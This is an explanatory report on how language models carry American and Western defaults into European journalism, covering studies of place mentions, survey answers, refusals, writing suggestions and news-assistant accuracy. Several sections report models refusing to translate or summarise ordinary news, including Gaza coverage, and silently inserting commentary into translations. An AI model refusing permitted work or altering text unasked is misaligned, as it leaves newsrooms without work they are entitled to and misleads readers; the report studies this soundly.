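$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to place $i$ and $n$ is the number of places. A value of 1 means that every place comes up equally often, and 0 that the model always names the same one. The measure fell in seven of eight models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, and the mentions shifted towards Japan and the United States. For the openly documented OLMo models the researchers could also test the version in between, after supervised fine-tuning (the technical name for training on example answers) and before training on preferences.

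| Model | Base | After example answers | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the change had happened by the middle column. The study concludes that the first clear signs of the bias appear in supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with LocQA's finding that instruction-tuned models give more American answers than their base models. But the base models already mentioned the United States often, so tuning strengthened a preference that came from pre-training. Base models also needed a differently worded prompt, which complicates the comparison. Their output is more random in general, so part of the drop in entropy may only mean that a tuned model gives its most likely answer more consistently.

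### Who writes the examples and who rates them

Example answers could produce such a preference without anyone intending it. A person who has to illustrate "a traditional ceremony" for readers anywhere will tend to pick a distinctive and familiar country, and Japan is an obvious choice. When other models write the examples, their tendencies can pass to the model trained on them. The study does not explain the preference for Japan. OLMo's developers publish their training examples, so someone could count those about Japan, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest examining the instructions as a next step.

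Preference training can then magnify a mild taste. The standard method aims for a model in which the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $r$ the score learned from raters, and $\beta$ a setting that keeps the new model close to the old one. Take two answers that the old model gives equally often, one phrased the way an American adviser would put it and one the way a Finnish adviser would. If raters prefer the American version 62% of the time, its score is 0.5 higher. With $\beta = 0.25$ that multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the new model gives the American version 88% of the time. The raters' disagreement has almost vanished from the output. The numbers are invented, but they show why a panel of raters does not need to be uniformly American to produce a model that sounds so.

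Outsiders cannot check whether this happens in commercial models, because developers say little about who wrote the examples or whose preferences they used. OpenAI's early account of its 40 contractors was unusually specific. Its later documentation for GPT-4 describes filtering the pre-training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic has published principles that a model uses to judge answers in place of human raters, including support for "life, liberty, and personal security". Written principles are easier to inspect than raters' tastes, but the model interprets them using assumptions it acquired earlier.

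### Chinese models, American answers

If the developer's nationality were the cause, models from elsewhere should lean elsewhere. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. The models answered 36 statements about moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The researchers standardised each set of answers to remove a general habit of giving high or low marks, and compared models with individual people by the angle between the two sets:

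$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i z_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the standardised answers of the model and the person to item $i$. With standardised answers this equals an ordinary correlation.

All twenty models were closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, the average gap was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, helped only slightly. Much of the gap came from questions about homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment. Like the Americans, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

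The other questionnaire is weaker evidence. The average Chinese answer on it was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people, so the Americans in that sample may have been easier to match. However, the models leaned toward the Americans considerably more than the average Chinese answer did. A more serious limitation for judging European fit is that the study had respondents from only two countries. A model with broadly Western, secular views would look American in such a comparison, and in the surveys that included Europeans, models were often closer to Nordic or Dutch opinion than to American opinion.

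Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, since the Chinese companies do not disclose their training data either. One possible cause is the dominance of English in web text. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which could have passed on those models' values. Developers everywhere also train models to be "harmless", which fits the high importance the American respondents gave to care. All three explanations involve materials or methods that companies share across borders. The US origin of the models most Europeans use is therefore a poor explanation of those models' values. A newsroom that replaces an American model with a Chinese one should not expect the values to change much, and the same could be true of a French model trained the same way.

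A model's country of origin shows much more in its answers on subjects that a government cares about. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, found that DeepSeek favoured China, although it also rated some Western leaders highly. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues put sensitive statements about China to fifteen models in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Three Chinese models that the researchers ran on their own servers refused or evaded 36% of the time, compared with 22% for the others. DeepSeek's hosted service did so 47% of the time, compared with about 20% for the other hosted services.

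### Refusals that depend on language and place

Content rules are the most deliberate of the possible causes. Developers train models to decline some requests and may add separate filters that block a question or an answer. Lipphardt and colleagues examined the combined effect with 1,118 statements on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other risky topics. They sampled these statements, presented each sampled one in 13 languages through connections that appeared to come from 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 responses.

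German had the highest outright refusal rate of the 13 languages, at 13.3%, which was 6.7 percentage points above English. The statements were translations of one another, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the models may reflect Germany's stricter rules on speech, but this is untested. For Zulu, where evasive answers were most common, they propose that training text is scarce and that the tokenizer may split harmless words into pieces that resemble forbidden ones. Finnish and Hungarian, like Zulu, build long words from many parts, but the study did not include them.

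Rates of refusal and evasion often depended more on the developer than on the language. On statements about sexuality in the German collection, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused or evaded 54.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Location also seemed to affect the rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded statements about German politics over half the time when the connection came from India, about 35% of the time from Germany and 29% from Brazil.

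The combined rates include ordinary disagreement, because the researchers' classifier counted "I strongly disagree" in reply to an insult about gay people as moderation. The researchers also sent most queries only once per setting, so some differences between places may be due to chance. They tested both a hosted and a downloaded copy of DeepSeek, which could have shown whether the rules are in the model or in the service around it. But the results section reports more evasion in the hosted copy (26.8% against 23.2%), while the abstract reports the opposite.

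Models can also apply one country's speech restrictions to users in another. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Meta and four other companies. Using an Australian connection, it asked for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive laws. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists Britain in the first group and Turkey in the second. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, and says it cannot tell whether the refusal pattern comes from training text, tuning or deliberate restrictions.

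### News that models would not translate

A newsroom does not choose what its sources say, so rules designed for chatbot users can interfere with its work. The GDELT Project, which monitors news from around the world, described this problem in a series of blog posts by Kalev Leetaru. The posts are undated, but their order in the blog's archive suggests that those on translation appeared around September 2023. *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* reports three problems. Models refused to translate mainstream news stories on the grounds that the stories conflicted with the company's values. They changed the tone, for example by turning "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies". They also inserted comments into the text. In the post's illustration, the translation of a Russian statement about removing "Nazis" from Ukraine includes an extra sentence calling the statement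 false, with nothing to mark it as an addition.

For a news agency, the inserted sentence is worse than a refusal, because an editor who doesn't read Russian may attribute the comment to the Kremlin. The post names no models for these examples and gives no counts. It also contrasts language models with older translation software, which it describes as neutral. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, disputes this, arguing that neural network translations in general are ideological in many of the ways human translations are.

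The next day's post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, says that models blocked news about Islam, gay and transgender people, women's issues and discrimination far more often than other news, so rules meant to protect these groups removed coverage of them. In *Experiments In Meme Tracking*, apparently from the summer of 2023, a Google model summarised one article on Saudi dress rules but refused to assess another for bias. ChatGPT gave different verdicts on the first article across several runs.

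*How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis*, apparently from that autumn, describes commercial models that would not summarise any coverage of Gaza. OpenAI relaxed its restrictions within about two weeks, while Google's chatbot kept refusing questions about the subject. Such a quick change suggests that OpenAI adjusted its rules rather than redoing pre-training, which makes this the clearest case of a developer's choice causing the failure. The post argues that the rules could not distinguish between writing something objectionable and summarising a report about it.

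Refusals of this kind have probably become rarer. By 2026 the GDELT Project was using Gemini 3 every morning to analyse Iranian television news, which would have been difficult under the rules of 2023. Some refusals persist. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Hunter reports that the company's on-device model still declined to summarise some articles, most consistently political ones, after the developer had switched off the adjustable filter. Gemini declined to answer a Fair Observer columnist's question in French, then fully answered a similar one in English about a commentator on the French channel CNews. When the columnist asked why, Gemini's reply attributed the refusal to an oversensitive safety filter, but a model's account of its own refusal is poor evidence of the cause.

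There is no known documented case of a language model refusing a European newsroom's copy about crime, nudity or hate speech, though editors may switch to another tool without writing about it. The best-known clash between a European newspaper and an American company's content rules came in 2016, when Facebook removed a photograph from the page of Norway's *Aftenposten*. It showed a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War, and Facebook restored it after an outcry. The German refusal rates in Lipphardt's study make it plausible that language models would also block newsroom material, but the statements in that test were designed to provoke. A court reporter's notes on an abuse trial may contain the same words for a different purpose, and a model that can tell the difference would have no reason to refuse them.

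## Effects on journalistic writing and judgement

A model's American assumptions, translated idioms and borrowed values matter to a newspaper only if they affect what it prints. A reporter's notes, a subeditor and a house style can each keep them out of print. Researchers have looked for effects on journalism by questioning models about it, giving them journalistic tasks, and studying what people write or publish with a model's help. Only the last approach can show an effect on professional output, and it is the hardest because publishers rarely reveal which sentences a model drafted.

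### GPT-4o answers a survey for journalists

The Worlds of Journalism Study surveys journalists in 75 countries about their work. *Going with the Mainstream* (Kang, Vos and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,326 American, 1,130 British and 1,221 German journalists to 39 of its questions with those of OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In 24 of the questions, respondents rate the importance of a role, such as scrutinising the powerful or providing entertainment. Four concern ethics, and eleven concern truth and knowledge. The prompt told the model to assume it was a journalist in 2023. The survey data were not yet public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

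Their measure is the inverted Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into another, counting how many answers have to move and how far. If the model gives a single answer $m$ on a five-point scale, where the greatest possible distance is 4, the score is

$$\text{IWD} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k\,|k - m|$$

where $p_k$ is the share of journalists who chose option $k$. Suppose the model answers 3. In one newsroom of ten, eight journalists also answer 3, one answers 2 and one answers 4. The average distance is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. In another newsroom, five answer 1 and five answer 5. Their average is also 3, but every journalist is two steps from the model, and the score is only 0.5. A group can therefore score badly because its members disagree with one another.

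GPT-4o's answers best fitted journalists who were centrist, worked full-time, had a bachelor's degree and worked for an organisation with a background in television. The fit was worst for right-leaning and part-time journalists, those without a degree and those at news agencies. These differences are mostly small. In Britain the fit score was 0.80 for left-leaning journalists, 0.77 for centrists and 0.75 for right-leaning ones, so left and right are about a fifth of a step apart on the five-point scale. Some groups are also small, with only 160 agency journalists across the three countries. The gaps were wider on single questions. On whether things are either true or false with nothing in between, the score was 0.93 for German centrists and 0.80 for right-leaning German journalists.

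Kang and colleagues found that, of the three countries, the model's answers matched those of journalists in Germany most closely. A model that had simply absorbed American journalism should have matched Americans best, so this counts against a simple account of American bias. However, a rougher comparison, using the model's answers and each country's averages from the study's supplement, makes Germany's lead look less secure. The table below gives the average gap between the model's answers and each country's averages for the 33 questions that journalists in all three countries answered.

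| Questions | Gap to American average | Gap to British average | Gap to German average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles (24) | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Ethics (4) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Truth and knowledge (5) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| All 33 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On this comparison, Germans are closest to GPT-4o only on roles. They are furthest from it on ethics, where the study reports them as the closest group by their clearest margin. For example, GPT-4o agreed that what is ethical depends on the situation (4 out of 5), while Germans tended to disagree (2.4) and Americans and Britons were close to neutral (2.9 and 3.0). The discrepancy is hard to explain because the Wasserstein distance can be larger than the gap between averages but never smaller. The researchers have published their code, so someone could trace the cause. Until that happens, it is safer to conclude that GPT-4o's answers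 favoured neither Americans nor Germans overall.

GPT-4o's answers seem closer to an ideal of journalism than to the views of working journalists. It rated 18 of the 24 roles as very or extremely important. It gave promoting peace and tolerance the top mark of 5, while the national averages ranged from 2.8 to 3.7. It gave supporting national development a 4, compared with about 2 in all three countries.

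Kang and colleagues also ran the survey in German, using the questionnaire that German journalists had received. The answers agreed well with the English ones (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model mostly fitted the same groups of German journalists. But on truth and knowledge, it fitted right-leaning journalists better than centrists, which it had not done in English.

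Small changes in wording had odder effects. When the prompt included the year 2023, the model's answers were closest to those it gave to the German questionnaire, but without the year they were closest to those it gave when told to be an American journalist. When the prompt assigned no role and the questions were about "a journalist's daily work" instead, its rating for supporting government policy rose from 1 to 4.

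The researchers warn that a model's survey answers do not translate directly into effects on newsroom use, and they present the work as a demonstration rather than a confirmatory test. The shift on government policy is a good reason to take that warning seriously. The instructions in a tool that shortens agency copy may not mention being a journalist, and a survey answer on whether truth is absolute has little to do with cutting 600 words to 400.

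### A reporter in ten countries

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?*, had five models write interview scripts in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. Their 4,000 prompts varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. In scripts set in the United States, reporters tended to ask about personal growth and choices, while in those set in China and Pakistan they asked people to explain their traditions.

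The basic measure is the percentage of scripts with an outsider's stance, $E_c$ for country $c$. A second measure, the standard deviation of this percentage across the ten countries, shows how unevenly a model treats them. The third compares the United States with the other nine:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{c \neq \text{US}} E_c - E_{\text{US}}$$

| Model | Outsider stance, United States | Russia | Papua New Guinea | Gap between the US and the other nine |
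|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% | 51.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 41.9% | 94.0% | 38.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 60.5% | 85.0% | 52.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 44.0 points |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0% | 57.6% | 79.2% | 39.2 points |

Russia is the only country in the test that could be called European, and its results are weak evidence of how the models would treat Denmark or France. A French company developed Mistral 7B, yet the model had both the lowest outsider rate for the United States and the largest gap. This fits the evidence from Chinese models that a developer's nationality has little effect on a model's outlook, although Mistral 7B is small and far from the company's best model.

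An outsider's stance is sometimes appropriate. A correspondent who interviews a Zambian writer for readers in London should ask questions that a Zambian reporter would find too obvious to ask. The prompts varied the interviewee but not the publication or its readers. If the models assumed foreign readers for every country except the United States, that is still an American default, but about the audience. A Danish newsroom that writes its request in Danish strongly indicates to the model who will read the article.

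The word choice is harder to defend. The most distinctive words in the Russian scripts included "ballet", "soviet", "winter" and "pancakes", while those in the American scripts included "inclusion", "individualism" and "immigrants". "Ballet" may appear because a fifth of the interviewees were dancers, but that does not explain "pancakes".

Wan and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap. Giving ChatGPT relevant passages about each country from Wikipedia or Reddit did not help, so missing knowledge was probably not the main cause. Guidelines telling the model to avoid stereotypes and ask open, factual questions worked better. They also tested two more elaborate methods. In one, a model criticised and rewrote its own script. In the other, three copies of the model with separate instructions handled the planning, criticism and rewriting. On a subset of 500 prompts, self-criticism cut GPT-4o's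 gap from 56 points to 13.

This is less of a success because the gap closed when GPT-4o wrote mostly as an outsider for every country, including the United States. In this subset, the share of American scripts written from an outsider's perspective rose from 0% to 72% after self-criticism, and the Russian share rose from 62% to 86%. The gap measures equal treatment, so it also improves when a model writes equally badly for every country. A local paper that wants its interviewer to sound local would be worse off.

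News judgement has had less attention. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) compared how language models and people chose among 30 articles from A European Perspective, a project through which public broadcasters share news across borders. Two of the top five articles chosen by Mistral Large, a bigger model from the same French company, matched the human choice. Thirty articles are too few to support firm conclusions, and the researchers had every article translated into English first. They acknowledge that translation may have removed linguistic and political nuances, which a test of regional fit most needs to keep.

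### Indian essays with American suggestions

The best-known experiment on people writing with a model comes from Cornell University. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could press one key to accept up to ten words at a time.

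The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions than Americans did (25% against 19%), and about half the text in the Indians' finished essays came from the model. Indians also changed accepted suggestions in more of their essays than Americans did. Both groups wrote faster with the suggestions, but each accepted suggestion saved the Indians less time.

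To test whether the essays converged, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely pairs of essays on the same subject matched. Similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. When only one group had suggestions, Indians' essays moved towards Americans' by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' moved towards Indians' by 0.12. The shift towards American writing was therefore larger, but neither effect is large. The significance tests also overstate how certain the result is, because they treat 6,960 pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote the essays and each essay appears in dozens of pairs.

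A second analysis used a simple program to guess each writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of the essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails to the boss, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". The emails contain no festivals or film stars that could identify the writer's country, so the suggestions must have changed the style too. Corrected grammar does not seem to be the reason, because errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

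The change is clearest in the essays. One unaided writer described biryani cooked in the Malabar style with nutmeg, served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with suggestions, praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". In essays about Diwali, family gatherings and happiness replaced the worship of Lakshmi. Suggestions had much less effect on what people chose to write about. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none did without them, but the share who chose Christmas hardly changed (14% against 13%).

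### Would Europeans be affected in the same way?

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to other countries. A European newsroom should expect a smaller effect, because the participants wrote about personal tastes, in English, which is a second language for most Indians, and had no editor. A Danish court reporter writes in Danish from notes that already contain the names, the charges and the verdict. The closest European parallel is probably a journalist who writes in English as a second language, for an international agency or the English edition of a national paper. Research on academic writing gives some reason for concern about such journalists. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that having a model rewrite whole research abstracts weakened the traces of the author's first language, although few researchers use a model so heavily.

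A newer experiment shows that AI drafts can change how people write even in their own language. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to a boss to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each person wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. A bilingual coder counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness per 100 words.

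| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | 0.23 (size only) |
| American | 0.53 (size only) | +4.90 |

In the experiment, Americans who used the models' drafts began apologising to their bosses about as readily as Japanese employees who used them stopped. This was almost inevitable, because the drafts supplied between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished emails. Someone who sends a draft almost unchanged adopts its style, and the change is largest when the draft is least like their own writing. The researchers also chose the drafts with the greatest contrast and excluded people who had not used both, including about a third of the Americans. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people accept a draft that does not suit them, but not how often they get one. The mismatch may partly correct itself when people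 prompt in their own language, because all three models that supplied drafts wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English.

This mechanism isn't specific to India or Japan, so it should affect Finnish or Polish reporters too. How much the published article changes will depend on how far the draft is from local practice and how much of it remains after editing. A journalist who asks for three headlines and rewrites the best one is likely to keep less of the model's text than one who has a press release turned into a finished story ten minutes before deadline.

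### Danish viewers and two advertisements

Readers may notice a foreign tone even when editors do not. For a master's thesis at Aalborg University, *Cultural Alignment in the Age of Large Language Models*, Jacobsen (2025) showed four Danes aged 24 to 27 two Danish commercials made with the help of AI. One was a Christmas film for the retailer Fleggaard and the other a spot for a sewer-cleaning firm, Kim's Kloakservice. Interviews suggested that cultural fit mattered more to the participants than technical quality. Irony, sincerity and moderation, which they associated with Danish culture, made the commercials feel relatable and authentic to them. Exaggerated, mechanical or overly promotional language put them off.

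Four interviewees cannot represent young Danes, let alone newspaper readers, and one of them was largely indifferent to the use of AI. They also saw no comparable commercials written by people, and many human copywriters exaggerate too. But the complaint is specific enough to be useful to an editor. Readers can feel that a text is trying too hard even when they find no grammatical or factual errors, and a reader who feels this about a news story may trust it less.

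### What reaches the page

Published journalism now includes text written by models, at least in the United States. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a detection program on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. The program flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated, far above its error rate of less than 0.1%. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40,000 articles from major, local and college media and found that the writing was becoming more uniform, especially in local outlets. Models appeared to write the opening more often than the ending. Neither study tested whether the articles suited their readers' country.

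The nearest European evidence concerns vocabulary. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took news sentences from 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each to a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and compared the model's ending with the real one. With up to 100,000 sentences per language, this shows which words the model overuses. The score for each word is

$$\text{LPR} = \log\frac{\ell_M}{\ell_H}$$

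where $\ell_M$ is the share of the model's endings that contain the word and $\ell_H$ the share of human ones, with a small correction so that words people never used can be scored. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's English endings and 16 of the human ones. The ratio is about 314, and its logarithm 5.75.

Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in real news from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages. The average increase across all 34 was 15.1%, while comparison words fell by 4.5%. The largest increases were in Romanian (89%), German (71%) and Czech (50%), compared with 25% in English. Verbs meaning "emphasise" were on the overused lists in 24 languages, including German *betonen*, Dutch *benadrukken* and Czech *zdůraznit*. One possible reason for this overlap is that word choices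 learned from training on mostly English preferences carry over into other languages.

These percentages describe rare words. In English news, "emphasize" rose from 18 to 26 occurrences per million words, which few readers would notice. Juzek also could not control for yearly changes in the mix of websites in the collection. A few new sites that publish many press releases could raise the count of words like "innovative" even if no journalist used a model. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, and the figures fell in eight languages, including Japanese and Korean. The data end in 2024 and include Finnish and Icelandic but no Danish, Norwegian or Swedish.

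Even if language models caused the whole increase, using *betonen* more often does not make a German article more American in its facts, values or choice of news. The increase would reflect a tendency of language models that American readers have also noticed in English. No known study measures whether published European journalism became less suited to its own country after a newsroom adopted a model.

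Such a study would need the model's draft, the edited article and comparable articles that journalists wrote without help, from before and after the change. Researchers could then count American examples, missing local context and breaches of house rules at each stage, and see which ones editors corrected. Publishers probably already have much of this material, because editing systems commonly store earlier versions of articles.

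## What AI assistants tell Europeans about the news

The public also asks chatbots about the news directly. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 international survey, 10% of people said they used chatbots for news, up three percentage points from a year earlier. Among those under 35 it was 16%, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Assistants often search the web before answering such questions, so a poor answer can come from the sources they find as well as from their training.

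### Twenty-two broadcasters mark the answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, across 14 languages. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists at each broadcaster then rated the answers on several criteria, recording no problems, some problems or significant problems for each. Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had at least some problem.

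| Significant problem with | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sources (missing, or not supporting the claim) | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% | 2% | 15% |

The last two columns give the EBU's comparison of countries and languages. Each broadcaster marked one set of answers, except Finland's Yle, which marked one in Finnish and one in Swedish. The comparison gives only the range, without identifying the broadcasters at either end, so it cannot show whether Lithuanians get worse answers than Germans.

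The differences are too large to be chance. A set contains about 120 answers. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{120}} \approx 0.045$$

and nearly all the sets would fall between 36% and 54%. But each broadcaster marked only its own answers, so a high rate may mean that the assistants did badly in that language or that the journalists were strict. The EBU tried to get everyone to apply the scale in the same way, and warns that differences probably remained.

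Every assistant and every broadcaster had answers with significant problems. The rate was 26% in even the best set of answers and 37% for the BBC, which asked its questions in English. Many of these problems therefore have little to do with a mismatch between an American model and a European user.

The rate of significant problems varied widely by assistant and subject. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three. It often wrote "according to Radio France", for example, and then linked to another outlet or to nothing, which may have been a clumsy response to the request for the broadcaster's own sources. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants struggled most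 with fast-changing stories and those that required them to separate claims from facts.

The study was a weak test of regional mismatch in news answers, so it does not show that such mismatch is rare. The shared questions were about Trump, Musk, NATO and other international stories. Broadcasters could add questions about their own countries, but the EBU left those out of the main figures, and no Danish or Polish broadcaster took part. The instruction to use a local broadcaster's reporting also gave the assistants a strong hint about the country, which most users would not provide.

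Some results do point to a mismatch. Answers in English were more likely to include at least one link, and the Georgian broadcaster GPB complained that most answers relied on English-language summaries despite the request for GPB's own reporting. Both suggest an advantage for English, but not a preference for American views.

At least one European answer clearly contained American material. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked about Orbán, Gemini claimed that SVT itself had pointed out that he was dismantling liberal democracy, and cited a link to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington. Gemini also listed SVT among Orbán's critics, which was the more serious mistake for SVT because its journalists have to be impartial. Gemini made similar mistakes with broadcasters elsewhere. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if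 an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Adapting an answer to the user's country can also make it inaccurate. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. Each answer stressed what mattered to its audience, but they can't both be right. The answers came from different assistants, so they don't show that either one changes its account from country to country.

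The figures are now well over a year old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat appears to have been published. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July 2026, still quotes the 45%. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports from the British fact-checking charity's new benchmark, which may eventually provide newer figures. Today's rate is probably lower than 45%, since the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37% between its first study, published in February 2025, and this one.

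### Whose reporting Hungarians see

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* examines which sources assistants use to answer questions about a country. Its Hungarian edition, published in August 2026, covers the free versions of ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral's Vibe. The researchers asked 20 questions in English and Hungarian, on subjects including the main political issues, the health service and local festivals. They reworded each question thousands of times and collected about 320,000 answers, but the edition's percentages come from a sample of 400 coded runs with 4,435 citations.

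| Source | Asked in Hungarian | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian-language newsrooms | 20.3% | 3.7% |
| English-language titles about Hungary | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| EU institutions | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Reuters | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Everything else | 69.1% | 74.3% |

The last row is calculated from the others. It includes foreign media, Hungary's statistical office, party websites and town halls, so the table doesn't fully separate domestic from foreign sources.

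The drop from 20.3% to 3.7% is too large to be sampling error. It mainly affects outsiders, such as foreign correspondents who do not read Hungarian. Hungarians who ask in Hungarian see far more of the national press, although Hungarian newsrooms still supply only a fifth of the citations.

The foreign sources are not particularly American. In English answers, the only American organisations among the twelve most-cited sources were the Associated Press and Human Rights Watch, with 3.4% between them. EU institutions alone had a larger share, and Reuters has its headquarters in London. The assistants seem to favour organisations that publish a lot in an easily searchable form, and the EU does so in Hungarian as well as English. Hungarian television, which many people rely on for news, barely appeared. On culture and local life, the websites of four city governments had a larger combined share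 than any newspaper.

Different assistants cite different sources. ChatGPT took 31% of its citations from EU institutions and Reuters, while Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited the Hungarian news site Telex most often. Mistral's assistant named 518 outlets, more than any other assistant. But it gave links for only 12% of its citations, and a small regional paper gains little from a mention without a link.

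The map does not show how much of the material came from independent or state-aligned outlets, because the center has not yet classified outlets this way. In Hungarian answers, Telex, 24.hu and HVG, usually regarded as independent, together supplied 8.2% of the citations. Origo and Index.hu, which assistants often warned users about because of their ownership or political ties, supplied 3.1%. These five newsrooms accounted for little more than half of the citations to the domestic press, so the ratio could change once the center has classified the rest.

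Index.hu was the tenth most-cited source overall, although seven of the ten assistants advised caution about it. The advice appeared when someone asked which media to trust, but the citations appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so few readers would have seen both.

Many of the warnings also describe the media as they were under Orbán, whose party lost power in April 2026 after 16 years. The public broadcaster, which received more warnings than any other source, has since been restructured. An assistant that learns a newspaper's reputation from years of articles will be slow to reflect a change of owner or editor. The warnings did have some basis. The Reuters Institute reports that the tabloid Blikk, another outlet on the caution list, began amplifying the governing party's messages after a deal with Index's owner. But only 16% of the warnings came with a supporting reference, so readers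 could seldom check them.

The Media and Journalism Research Center found a similar pattern in Romania. The European Commission and the OECD were the most-cited sources overall. The assistants cited national newsrooms such as Digi24 and Libertatea when asked in Romanian, but mostly left them out when asked in English.

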